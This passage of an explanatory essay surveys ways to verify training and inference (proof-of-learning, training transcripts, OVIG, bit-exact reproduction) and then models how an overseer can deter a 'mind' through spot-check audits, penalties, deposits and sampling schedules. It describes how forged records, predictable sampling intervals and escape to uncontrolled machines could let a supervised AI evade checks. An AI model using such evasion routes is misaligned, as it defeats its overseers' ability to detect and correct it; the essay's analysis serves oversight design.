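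new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Trainers usually save the weights from time to time as *checkpoints*, and the steps between one checkpoint and the next form a segment. Anyone who has the first checkpoint, the batches and the settings can repeat those steps and compare the result with the second checkpoint. The settings include the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

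### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the first of these designs for two uses. If a thief copied a model and claimed to have trained it, the real trainer could refute the claim by producing a record of the training, which the thief could not do. A company that spreads training over other people's machines could also check that each machine did its share. In both cases, a valid record is meant to establish that someone did the computation and carried out the steps correctly. A forgery counts as a success only if it takes less computation than honest training, because a cheat who redoes the whole training saves no computation.

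The procedure has five steps:

1. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps. It also logs the settings, the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples.
2. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting point. If the trainer claims to have started from random weights, a statistical test compares them with the distribution that the trainer named. If it started from an existing model, that model needs its own record.
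4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved in each interval of *k* steps, and picks the *Q* largest moves in each *epoch*, or pass through the training data.
5. The verifier retrains those intervals. It accepts each one if its own result lies within a set distance, δ, of the saved weights.

The verifier checks the largest steps because honest training mostly takes small ones, while a forger who joins unrelated pieces of training leaves a jump where they meet. Jia and colleagues tested this on small image-recognition models trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. When they joined two unrelated runs into one record, the jump was far larger than any honest step. A verifier would find it by rerunning the largest step in each epoch, which is only 200 of the 78,000 steps. Rerunning 200 steps chosen at random would find the jump one time in 390.

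The share of the training that the verifier repeats is Q × k/S, where S is the number of steps in an epoch. With a checkpoint after every step and one check per epoch, this is 1/390, or about 0.26%. But saving every step takes about 84 gigabytes even for the smaller of the two models, which had about 270,000 weights and needed about a megabyte for each of its 78,000 checkpoints. Saving once per epoch, as many trainers already do, cuts this to about 216 megabytes. Each epoch then contains only one interval, so checking one interval per epoch means repeating the entire training.

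### Numerical noise and the tolerance

The verifier has to allow a distance δ because repeating the same training steps rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run.

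Small differences between repeated runs build up during training. Jia and colleagues repeated a whole run with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. On their smaller model, the two results ended up about 95% as far apart as two models trained independently. When they repeated one step at a time, starting from the saved weights each time, the largest gap was about 0.1% of that distance. The verifier therefore has to restart from saved weights often enough to keep this noise well below the differences it is checking for.

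They also tried software settings that remove some of the randomness. On the smaller model, the settings reduced the gap for a whole run to about 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The settings didn't reduce the gap on the larger model.

Because the rerun only has to match within a tolerance, the verifier also can't check it by comparing short hashes. Weights that differ only in the last digit have unrelated hashes, so the verifier needs the saved weights themselves. Jia and colleagues decided against hash trees for this reason. Newer designs still use hash trees, but to stop the trainer from changing its checkpoints later.

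The tolerance δ also leaves room for cheating. It must be large enough that the verifier doesn't reject honest trainers whose hardware differs from its own, but if it is too large, the verifier accepts steps that nobody computed honestly.

### A predictable choice of intervals

The other weak point of proof-of-learning is how the verifier chooses intervals. It retrains those with the largest moves, so the trainer can use the record to work out which intervals will be checked before submitting anything. Publishing a timestamped record doesn't prevent this, because no unpredictable challenge follows. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that a trainer who knew the value of *Q* could get around their rule, and suggested checking more intervals, adding some at random, or testing the model's accuracy along the way.

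Later researchers produced false records that pass the check and take less computation than honest training. One of their papers, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), includes all seven of the original designers among its authors.

A verifier has reason to check both the largest moves and a random sample. Checking the largest moves finds some breaks that a small random sample would almost certainly miss, and adding random checks would stop the trainer from knowing the whole selection in advance.

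### Why a formal guarantee is hard

Fang and colleagues also concluded that nobody can prove this kind of check is secure without understanding much more about how deep learning works.

Part of the difficulty is choosing the tolerance, which is how far the verifier's step may differ from the recorded one. Fang and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that each step has a smallest tolerance that lets the verifier accept honest work, say, 99% of the time. But calculating it would require a precise model of the noise, which depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training, and no such model exists. A single tolerance for the whole run will be too loose at some steps. Fang and colleagues suggest scaling the tolerance to the size of each step, which also limits how far the two steps can differ in direction. This stopped every forgery they knew of, but they could not prove that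 it would stop a better one.

Sampling can also miss a false step. A partial check is as reliable as a full one only if the verifier checks what Fang and colleagues call a *representative subset*, meaning a set of steps that always includes a false one if the record contains any. They describe finding such a set as an open problem. If a forger can put one false step anywhere and compute the rest correctly, no set smaller than the whole record is representative, because any omitted step could be the false one.

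The last difficulty is that many different training runs could in principle end at the same weights, so a cheat who already has the finished model might construct one of them with less work than the original training took. To rule this out, researchers would need to know whether only one training path leads to the final weights, which is another open question. Fang and colleagues did not turn this gap into a practical attack.

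### Testing which data went into a model

A regulator may care less about whether a developer did the computation than about what data the model learned from, such as instructions for breaking into computers. A developer that used forbidden data has done all the computation but wants to hide some of the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checks for this case. The developer hands over a *training transcript*, which consists of the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier must assume that the developer will use as much computation as it can on a deception, even if that is more than honest training would take.

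Retraining takes too much computation to do for every segment, so the verifier first runs a cheap test that relies on how models memorise. Right after training on an example, a model does slightly better on it than on similar examples it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as:

memorisation = average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example

In an honest transcript, the model's memorisation of a training example is highest at the first checkpoint after it trained on that example, and then fades. If the developer made up a checkpoint without training on the listed data, this pattern is missing. The verifier can test every segment using 1% of that segment's examples, which takes about 1.3% of the computation used for training.

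The verifier can use the same measurement to estimate the largest share of the listed data that a developer could have skipped. It measures how much memorisation of each held-out example rose during a segment, and finds the value that 10% of these increases fall below. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below that value. If only 2% of the segment's listed examples do, the developer could have skipped at most about a fifth of them. In tests where Choi and colleagues left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data, the estimate consistently distinguished these segments from segments with nothing left out.

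The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset and a short number of its choice. As with Fiat–Shamir, changing one example gives an unrelated hash, so the developer can't design its data around a convenient path through training. This makes it harder to construct a second training history for the same model, though Choi and colleagues don't claim to have proved it impossible.

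The main tests used a version of GPT-2 trained for 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. One segment included undisclosed data, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data in the form of code. The memorisation test did not detect either addition, because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. But the weights moved unusually far during that segment, which gave the verifier a reason to retrain it, and retraining revealed the difference. If a developer adds data throughout the run, the verifier can catch it by retraining a few random segments.

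Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. These methods therefore can't yet detect a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, which a developer may be able to insert with few examples. Their protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the developer can't hash the dataset in advance because much of it comes from the model's own attempts at a task.

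### OVIG

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also addresses outsourced work, but its design is much closer to the audit of committed computation. A customer pays a provider to adapt an existing model to the customer's data. The customer publishes the starting model, data, settings and order of batches in advance. The provider trains the model, saves its state every *s* steps and commits to the saved states by posting the root of their hash tree on a blockchain. A public random value then helps determine which intervals an audit committee checks. The committee also confirms that the record starts with the agreed model and ends with the delivered one.

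For each sampled interval, every committee member repeats the training from the state saved at the start. It then calculates the gradient on the same batch for its own end weights and for the provider's, and compares the two gradients number by number. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest and checks 23 points in the ranking, each against its own limit. If the verifier calculated only one overall distance, small differences elsewhere could hide a large change to a few weights. Using many limits makes this harder.

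Su and colleagues set these limits by measuring how far gradients drifted apart during honest training on ten kinds of graphics processor, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They set limits from the first 100 steps and tested them on the next 3,000. In the worst of seven set-ups, the limits wrongly rejected 0.433% of steps. For actual use, they made the limits three times looser. Limits set on one combination of data and hardware then wrongly rejected an average of 0.055% of intervals on another. The highest rate was 1.1%, when they applied limits from a set of mathematics problems to general instructions.

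These are rates per interval, and a single rejection fails the provider. If the rejections are independent and the committee samples 25 intervals, a rate of 0.055% would fail about 1.4% of honest providers, and a rate of 1.1% would fail about 24%. Su and colleagues assume a rate of 0.5% for a whole job and call this conservative, but it isn't when the limits come from a different kind of data.

They also tested four ways of cheating on models for text, images and image generation: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with less precision than promised, and altering the training data. They cheated in 200 of 1,000 intervals and checked all 1,000. Every bad interval failed and every honest one passed. The average bad interval exceeded the limits by a factor of at least 700. The experiment tested the check but not the random draw that decides which intervals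 the committee examines.

A more careful cheat tried to make the model give specific wrong answers while keeping each change within the limits. Without limits, it succeeded for 86% of its targets on the language model Qwen3-4B. Under OVIG's limits it never succeeded, even with 2,000 steps between saved states. When Su and colleagues replaced those limits with a single distance between weights, in the style of proof-of-learning, it succeeded for every target with the same 2,000-step gap. A memorisation test based on Choi and colleagues' work didn't reduce the 86% success rate, which fits their warning about small changes. Su and colleagues tested simplified versions of the rival checks, and a cheat using a different method might do better against their own check.

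Su and colleagues estimated the computation for a million-step run that trains one part of Qwen3-4B (about 25 million weights). Saving the state every 2,000 steps divides the record into 500 intervals. If a committee of five checks 5% of them, the audit would add 14.3% to the job's computation. Saving every 2,000 steps instead of every step also cuts storage from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes.

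A 5% sample will usually miss a single bad interval, so OVIG requires the provider to pay a deposit, which the provider loses if the committee finds a bad interval. Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about $490 for a 5% sample and $2,440 for a 1% sample.

The design isn't meant to catch cheating that keeps the gradients within the limits or that targets the optimizer's stored values, which some training methods carry from step to step. It also assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it lets the committee see the data.

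### Reproducing a computation exactly

A verifier that could reproduce the rounding exactly would not need a tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that this is usually possible for *inference*, which means running a finished model. Rounding depends on the order in which graphics processors combine partial sums, and that order depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests they handle at once. If those conditions stay the same, the order usually does too. The results look random mainly because nobody records the conditions.

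Cankaya ran language models repeatedly with ordinary, unmodified software to test whether the results would be identical. They matched to the last bit when the runs used the same processor model, software versions, weights, division of work between processors, and number of simultaneous requests. The content of the other requests made no difference. Some compressed models gave varying results because their software let several processing units add to the same number in whatever order they finished. Switching to other software for the same kind of compressed model removed the variation.

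An operator has to record little more than its fixed setup and the number of requests at each step. Cankaya's approach doesn't slow the model down, whereas Verde's library of reproducible operations does.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia processors on an ordinary computer. In a test on one block of Qwen3-4B with a 4,000-token text, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that he compared. A verifier could therefore check a sample without owning the same hardware. If an operator misreports 0.1% of its records, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record. Cankaya estimates that rerunning such a sample every day would take about three large server processors, or at least 30 including the extra work of imitating the rounding.

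Cankaya's work, which won a Best Paper award at a 2026 workshop on technical AI governance, covers only inference. Training adds a backward pass, which computes the gradient, and often combines gradients from many machines. Some widely used software for the backward pass adds numbers in whatever order the processing units finish, which produces real randomness. Deterministic replacements exist, and Cankaya cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that leading developers already prefer them. The approach may therefore carry over to training that uses deterministic software, but Cankaya didn't test this.

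An earlier system for exact training records rounding decisions so that a verifier can repeat them. Su and colleagues estimated that its verification overhead was 4.75 times OVIG's and that it needed about 1,150 times as much storage.

Exact reproduction would solve only one of the problems that Fang and colleagues describe. The verifier could compare hashes and reject a sampled interval for a single wrong bit, so a dishonest trainer could no longer hide errors within a tolerance. The trainer could still hide a false step in an interval that the verifier doesn't sample, and nobody would know whether a different training history could produce the same model with less computation.

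### Training records and a mind's trace

A trainer who follows the agreed procedure has usually done nothing wrong, so rerunning a segment of the training is enough to check it. Someone overseeing a mind must also check whether the rule the mind follows is acceptable. Choi and colleagues' training transcripts come closest to allowing this second check, because a regulator that trusts the list of training data can search it for forbidden items.

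None of these designs reliably catches a rare violation from a small sample, whether a developer hides a few training examples or a mind sends one forbidden message.

| | Training record | A mind's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Does a rerun give the same result? | Usually only within a tolerance; perhaps exactly with deterministic software | Exactly, if the program is deterministic and the trace includes every input |
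| What counts as a violation? | Saved weights that don't follow from the declared data and settings | A false transition, or a correct computation that breaks the rule |
| What does a violator gain? | Saved computation, credit for another's model, or a hidden change to the model | Whatever the rule forbids, possibly from a single bad segment |
| What does a passed check show? | The trainer did the sampled work as declared, within the tolerance | The sampled segments are correct and kept the rule |

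## Can penalties make up for a low chance of being caught?

An overseer that checks a random 1% of the segments of a mind's computation misses a single bad segment 99 times out of 100. The checks may still prevent the violation if the penalty is so large that the mind won't take a 1% risk of being caught. This works only if the mind weighs that risk and the overseer can take enough away from the mind.

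### How large the penalty has to be

V is what a violation is worth to the mind, F is the penalty, and p is the probability of being caught. V and F must be in the same unit, such as days of running time. We assume for now that the mind breaks the rule whenever it would gain on average.

If the mind keeps its gain even when the overseer catches it, it gets V for certain and pays F with probability p. On average it ends up with V − pF, which is a loss if

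F > V/p

If the overseer can take the gain back, the mind keeps V only when it escapes. On average it then ends up with (1 − p)V − pF, which is a loss if

F > V(1 − p)/p

With a catch probability of 1%, the penalty has to exceed 100 times the gain, V, if the mind keeps the gain when caught, and 99 times if it doesn't. Taking the gain back hardly matters here because the mind is rarely caught. It matters much more when the overseer catches cheating more often, lowering the necessary penalty from 2V to V at a catch probability of 50%, and from 1.11V to 0.11V at 90%.

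F covers everything the mind loses when the overseer catches it, including its future. For example, a mind might expect to run for another ten years (about 3,650 days) and know that the overseer will shut it down after a failed audit. If the chance of being caught is 1%, that threat deters any violation worth less than 36.5 days of running time to the mind, but not one worth two months.

### What the unchecked segments are worth

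The chance of being caught depends on how many segments the mind has to spoil to get what it wants. The table assumes that the violation has a fixed total value V and the overseer samples 1% of a day's 86,400 one-second segments.

| Bad segments | Catch probability | Penalty needed if the mind keeps the gain | Penalty needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 100V | 99V |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5V | 9.5V |
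| 60 | 45.3% | 2.2V | 1.2V |
| 600 | 99.8% | 1.0V | 0.002V |

If the mind needs ten minutes of forbidden computation, the overseer will almost certainly catch it, so taking back the gain is nearly enough to deter the mind. But the penalty has to be about a hundred times the gain if the mind can get the whole gain from one second of computation. Overseers should plan for the one-second case, because a forged record can reduce a long violation to one false transition.

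Some violations bring a gain for every second they last, as when a mind secretly spends its time working for someone else. Suppose each one-second segment spent this way is worth v, and the mind loses all its gains if the overseer catches it but faces no further penalty. Each extra bad segment then adds to the gains but also raises the chance of losing them all. If the overseer checks a random 1% of segments, the mind does best by spoiling about 100, which gains it 37v on average. Checking 10% reduces this to about 3.5v. At the 1% rate, an added penalty of just over 99v would make the mind lose on average from even one bad segment, and more bad segments would increase the expected loss.

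A fixed penalty is less effective if the mind keeps its gains. Deterring a mind from spoiling one segment takes a penalty of 100v, but deterring it from spoiling 600 takes about 601v, because the penalty is the same however many segments it spoils. The overseer can correct this by demanding proofs for the whole record after the first failure and imposing a penalty of more than 100v for every bad segment it finds.

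A mind that repeats a violation is more likely to be caught. If it commits a one-second violation every day, a 1% sample will more likely than not catch one by day 69. But repetition doesn't reduce the penalty the overseer needs. The mind gets away with 99 violations on average before its first failed audit, so the penalty for that failure still has to exceed 99 times the daily gain.

### Severity instead of certainty

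Economists have long studied the trade between the probability of punishment and its severity. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time on something else. He wrote the expected value of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the income from the offence, including any satisfaction, and f is the penalty expressed in money. U measures how much a sum of money matters to the offender. If every dollar matters equally, the formula reduces to Y − pf, the same calculation that gave F > V/p.

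Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged while saving money on police and courts. Society then loses least by catching almost no offenders and punishing the few it catches extremely severely. If offenders dislike risk, the case for rare, severe punishment is even stronger.

An overseer faces the same temptation, because a larger sample means more proofs, whereas doubling the threatened penalty takes no computation at all.

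Becker didn't think this argument fitted actual crime. He cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the size of the punishment did. In his model, this means offenders like risk. They would rather face a 1% chance of losing 100 days than a 50% chance of losing two, although they lose one day on average either way. Society should then catch a substantial share of them. He also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. An overseer can't assume that a mind dislikes risk, so the two formulas for F are safer as minimums than as targets.

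### Covert security

The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell made a similar compromise in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), which considers parties who compute something together from private data, such as bidders in an electronic auction. Protocols that prevented all cheating took too much work to be practical, while much faster ones assumed that everyone followed the instructions. Aumann and Lindell designed protocols for parties who will cheat if they can get away with it but fear for their reputation. If such a party cheats, the others detect it with at least a fixed probability, called the *deterrence factor*.

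In the basic protocol, one party makes two encrypted copies of the program the two will run and sends them to the other. The receiver picks one at random, demands the keys to open it, and checks that it contains the right program. The two parties then run the unopened copy. If the sender tampered with one copy, the receiver has a 50% chance of catching it. This chance, called the deterrence factor, rises to 90% with ten copies.

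The odds are the same as in a spot check with one bad segment, so the checker has to open nine copies out of ten to have a 90% chance of catching the cheating. This is practical here because a few spare copies take little work. The simplest version of the protocol takes about twice the work of one that assumes everyone follows the instructions. Nargis and Hasan's *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* also describes covert protocols as significantly more efficient than those that prevent all active cheating.

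Aumann and Lindell's definitions differ in whether a cheating party can still gain when it is caught. Under their intermediate definition, it may learn the other party's private data even when the protocol detects the cheating. Under the strictest, a party that is caught learns nothing. This difference remains even if the deterrence factor is 100%, because detection doesn't erase what the cheating party has already learned.

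Aumann and Lindell's weakest definition lets a party look at the available information before deciding whether to cheat. They considered this a drawback, since the party can wait until the data is worth the risk. A mind can usually wait too. If it comes across an opportunity worth 100 ordinary violations, a penalty based on ordinary ones won't deter it. The overseer therefore has to base the penalty, F, on the largest gain the mind might encounter, which the overseer may not be able to estimate.

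### Deterring people who want to save work

Cheating is much easier to deter when the cheater's only gain is avoiding the work. In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) propose a network in which strangers' servers run AI models for customers. A server that answers a request earns a reward R for work that costs it C. With probability p, the network has a second server repeat the work. If the two answers differ, the other servers vote on which is wrong, and the server at fault pays a penalty S.

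A server that makes up an answer saves C, but loses both R and S if the second server exposes it. Honesty therefore pays if p(R + S) > C. Zhang and Wang also allow for a cheat that controls a fraction *r* of the servers, in which case the second server may belong to the cheat and confirm the false answer. The network then needs

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

In Zhang and Wang's example, the reward is 1.2 times the cost of the work, the penalty is 150 times the cost, and the cheat controls 10% of the servers. They conclude that repeating 0.735% of requests, or about one in 136, would then prevent fraud completely if every server acts rationally.

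The low rate depends on their assumption that a false answer gains the server only the usual reward and the saved work. Their more general theorem also covers larger gains, and the required audit rate rises quickly with them. Even if no other server colludes, the network has to repeat 25% of requests when the bribe for a false answer is 50C, and 87% when it is 1,000C. These figures assume that the server loses the bribe if the second server exposes the false answer.

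In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise the small audit rate in Zhang and Wang's design because it requires large deposits and rarely catches a cheat. They propose a system for paid AI training that can work with no penalty beyond the lost payment. As in OVIG, the trainer commits to the weights saved at the end of each stage, and a verifier reruns a random sample of stages. The protocol fixes the random choices in training, so an honest rerun should give the same weights, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

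Suppose a job has 1,000 stages, costs the trainer M and pays 2M, and the verifier reruns one stage at random. A trainer that skips 100 stages saves 0.1M but has a 10% chance of losing the payment, an average loss of 0.2M. The average loss is twice the saving however many stages the trainer skips, so it earns most by running them all. Checking one stage in 1,000 is enough because skipping a single stage saves so little.

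Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result that covers trainers who compete to finish first and bad stages that pass half of their checks. Without a penalty, the number of checks that guarantees honesty grows only with the logarithm of the number of stages. If the job pays 2M and there is little competition, 31 checks are enough for 1,000 stages and 59 for a million. If a cheat also has to pay a penalty equal to the payment, two checks are enough for a job of any length.

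Bad stages can pass half their checks because of how Zhao and colleagues handle the *verifier's dilemma*. If the threat of detection deters all cheating, verifiers never find anything, so they can save work by reporting success without checking. Cheating then becomes worthwhile again. Zhao and colleagues therefore have honest trainers plant harmless deviations, called flags, in some stages, and they pay verifiers for identifying which of two types each flag is. A dishonest trainer can pass off a bad stage as a flag, with an even chance of getting away with it. The dilemma is less serious for an overseer that checks cryptographic proofs, because checking them takes little work.

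The system was tested on two small image-recognition tasks, with training split into 1,000 stages. Checking 50 stages took each verifier 6.1% as long as the training, and the design uses five verifiers, so the checks added about 31% to the computing time. The verifiers would catch a single bad stage only about 2.5% of the time, because they have a 5% chance of checking it and a 50% chance of recognising it. That is enough to deter a trainer who would save a thousandth of the training cost by cheating, but not one who is paid to sabotage the model.

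Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that trainers may have such outside motives. They prove that if a saboteur corrupts at least 120 of the 1,000 stages, a verifier that checks 50 will pass the job at most 5% of the time. To limit the damage when fewer stages are corrupted, they suggest looking for unusually large changes in the weights, but they leave the details to future work.

### Where penalties fail

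A penalty can't exceed what the violator has to lose. Zhao and colleagues point out that an infinite penalty would trivially solve the problem but would require an infinite deposit. They cite an intern's sabotage of AI training at the Chinese company ByteDance, which reportedly sought $1.1 million in damages from the intern, an amount few interns could pay.

If F is the most that the overseer can take, and the mind also loses its gain, deterrence requires a catch probability of

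p > V/(V + F)

If a violation is worth as much to the mind as everything it could lose, deterring it therefore requires a more than 50% chance of catching it. If the violation fits into one segment, the overseer has to check more than half of the day's segments. A mind that expects the overseer to shut it down tomorrow anyway may have nothing to lose, and then no sample short of a full proof would deter it.

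Penalties also depend on the overseer still controlling the mind when the audit ends. If the mind uses its forbidden message to move to a machine that the overseer doesn't control, it keeps the gain and may escape the penalty. In other cases the overseer can punish the mind but can't recall the message.

Penalties can't deter some violations. A programming error, or a mind that an attacker has taken over, will break the rule whatever the penalty. A mind may also break a rule because it believes this is right, and accept the punishment. Random sampling still catches these violations as often as any others with the same number of bad segments.

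The most serious problem is that V measures the value of the violation to the mind, not the harm to everyone else. A mind might sell the passwords to a hospital's computers for one day of running time. If it calculates as the formulas assume, a penalty of just over 100 days deters it, however much damage the sale would do. But suppose that one mind in 1,000 ignores penalties, and that the sale does damage equivalent to a million days of running time. The average damage is then 1,000 days per mind, and a larger penalty would not reduce it.

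Becker's own method accounts for this harm, because it minimises the sum of the damage from offences, the cost of enforcement and the cost of punishment. When the damage is enormous and some violators ignore penalties, reaching the lowest total takes much more checking than deterrence alone would require.

### Deposits, forfeiture and larger samples

A deposit ensures that the overseer can collect the penalty. The mind gives up something valuable before the run and gets it back after passing the audit. The table shows how large the deposit must be if the whole violation fits into one segment and the overseer can also take back the gain. Proving work is measured in runs, based on a full proof taking as much work as 80 runs, and excludes sealing and anchors.

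| Share of segments sampled | Proving work | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 99V |
| 5% | 4 | 19V |
| 10% | 8 | 9V |
| 25% | 20 | 3V |
| 50% | 40 | V |
| 90% | 72 | 0.11V |

Raising the sample from 1% to 5% takes 3.2 more runs and reduces the deposit by 80V, while raising it from 50% to 90% takes 32 more runs and reduces the deposit by less than V. Su and colleagues calculated deposits for outsourced training that follow the same pattern. Large deposits also burden honest minds, which can't use what they have deposited and could lose it through a false alarm.

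The overseer has to control a mind's gain until the audit is over to be able to take it away. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that customers of AI services could pay only if the answer passes the check. They argue that a low chance of catching a cheat on any one request can be acceptable for these services, since a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model will face many checks. The overseer of a mind could likewise delay payments and new privileges until the mind passes the day's audit, but it can't withhold a reward that comes from someone else.

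The overseer can also use larger samples to enforce more important rules. It makes more sense to raise the sample for whole periods, such as days when the mind has access to dangerous data, than to set a separate sample size for each rule. One false transition can hide a violation of any rule, so checking the most important rule in 50% of segments requires the mind to prove that the transitions in those segments are correct. Checking minor rules in only 1% of segments would then save little.

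If even one violation would be intolerable, the overseer needs a full proof before the violation can do any harm. The overseer would have to hold each outgoing message until the mind had proved the computation behind it. If that computation took an hour, a proof that takes 80 times as much work would delay the message by more than three days on one machine. Splitting the proof among many machines would shorten the delay, but the mind would still need all 80 hours of machine time.

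## Which segments should be checked?

In the calculations so far, the overseer is equally likely to check every segment of the mind's day and ignores how the checks are spaced. It can sometimes catch more violations with the same number of proofs by spacing its checks evenly or concentrating them where a violation would be worth most.

### Spacing the sample

Suppose the overseer checks 864 of the day's 86,400 one-second segments, or 1%. It can pick one of the first 100 segments at random and check every hundredth segment from there, instead of drawing all 864 independently. This is *systematic sampling*, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines as selecting items at a fixed interval.

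If a violation fills 60 seconds in a row, 60 of the 100 possible starting points put a check inside it, so the overseer catches it with 60% probability. A plain random sample of the same size catches it only about 45% of the time. Both samples contain 0.6 bad seconds on average, but a plain sample sometimes hits the same violation more than once, and the extra hits don't make detection any more likely. This can't happen with systematic checks, because they are more than a minute apart.

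The fixed interval also creates a weakness. If the mind breaks the rule for one second every 100 seconds, the sample contains either all of the bad seconds or none of them. The chance of detecting any of them is 1%, whether there are 60 violations or 864, which is a full day's worth. A mind that knows the interval can choose this spacing even though it can't predict the starting point. A faulty routine that runs every 100 seconds would produce the same pattern by accident.

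The overseer can avoid this weakness by dividing the day into 864 blocks of 100 seconds and checking one random second from each block. This is a form of *stratified sampling*, which means dividing a population into groups and sampling each group separately. Sixty violations spaced 100 seconds apart now fall into 60 different blocks. Each has an independent 1% chance of detection, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

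| Violation | Plain random sample | Every 100th second | One random second per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds in a row | 45% | 60% | 51% to 60% |
| 60 seconds, spaced 100 seconds apart | 45% | 1% | 45% |
| One second | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With one draw per block, the chance of catching a one-minute violation is 60% if the whole minute lies inside one block and 51% if it is split equally between two. The chance never falls below about 45%, however the mind arranges 60 bad seconds, so this method is a safer default than a fixed interval. No spacing improves the odds of catching a single bad second.

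### Inspection games

A violator has more to gain in some segments than in others. The mind might be able to do far more damage during a second when it can send data to the outside world than during one when it can't. The overseer could check the segments with more at stake more often, but by how much?

Game theorists have studied similar questions as *inspection games*. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher and Kuhn introduced these games in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor arms control agreements. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the simplest version, in which an inspector decides whether to inspect and another player decides whether to break the law, without seeing each other's choice. The other player would always break the law if the inspector never inspected, but the inspector would stop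 inspecting to save effort if the other player never broke it. In the only stable outcome, both choose at random, so some violations still happen.

An inspector can do better by announcing a random plan and reliably carrying it out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses Dresher's game, in which the inspector spreads a few inspections over many periods while the other player counts them. If the inspector commits to the right plan, the other player obeys the law as long as inspections remain. A mind in a sealed audit finishes the whole day's work before the overseer draws any segments, so it can't wait until the inspections run out to cheat.

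To find the right rate for each segment, the overseer can apply the deterrence condition from the previous section to each one separately. Suppose a violation in segment *i* is worth vᵢ to the mind, which loses this gain and pays a penalty F if the overseer catches it. The mind then gains nothing on average when the overseer checks the segment with probability

pᵢ = vᵢ / (vᵢ + F)

At exactly this rate the mind loses nothing either, so the overseer should check slightly more often.

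*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) derives a more general formula for auditing people who may make false claims, for example to get a benefit. It sets the audit rate for each kind of claim at (payment − *u*)/penalty, where *u* is the average gain from lying that the auditor will tolerate. If *u* is zero and the penalty is the payment v plus F, the rate is v/(v + F).

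In Virginia, a driver who evades a toll must pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With the full fee, checking 4.8% of drivers would remove the expected gain from evading a $5 toll, while a $20 toll would require checking 17%. Chinese fines for unlicensed exports are instead five to ten times the illegal turnover. When a penalty grows in proportion to the gain, as these fines do, the same audit rate works for violations of every size. Weighting checks by value is therefore useful mainly when the penalty is fixed or has an upper limit.

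### A worked example

Suppose that 86,300 of the day's segments are worth 1 each to a violator, the other 100 are worth 1,000 each, and the penalty F is 10,000. The overseer has to check each ordinary segment with probability 1/10,001, which comes to about 8.6 checks a day. It has to check each valuable segment with probability 1,000/11,000, or 9.1%, which adds about 9.1 checks. About 18 checks a day are therefore enough. An overseer that used one rate for all segments would have to check 9.1% of them, or about 7,850 a day.

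The number of checks depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty F | Rate for ordinary segments | Rate for valuable segments | Expected checks, weighted | Expected checks, one rate for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 136 | 43,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.1% | 18 | 7,850 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 2 | 855 |

The overseer can publish these rates as long as the mind can't predict which segments will be drawn. To make the same number of checks every day, the overseer can draw ten of the 100 valuable segments and nine of the others.

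Ordinary segments need some checks even though each is worth little. Skipping them would roughly halve the number of checks, but the mind could then break the rule in all 86,300 of them without risk. Its total gain would be 86,300, far more than from any one valuable segment.

The calculation assumes that the overseer knows what each segment is worth to the mind and can collect the penalty, and that the mind acts on its average gain. The overseer must also either take back everything the mind gained that day or charge the full penalty for each bad segment it finds. If it took back only the gain from the segments it caught and charged the penalty once, a mind that broke the rule in two valuable segments would gain about 83 on average.

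Such a small sample also prevents violations only by deterring them. The overseer would miss a violation in a valuable segment 91% of the time, and would miss a programming error that affected one ordinary segment 10,000 times out of 10,001. When there are only 100 valuable segments, the overseer does better to check all of them, as it checks all anchors. Proving those 100 and nine of the others would take about a tenth as much work as the day's run, assuming that proving a segment takes 80 times as much work as running it. Value weights are more useful when there are too many valuable segments to prove them all.

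### Violations that can move

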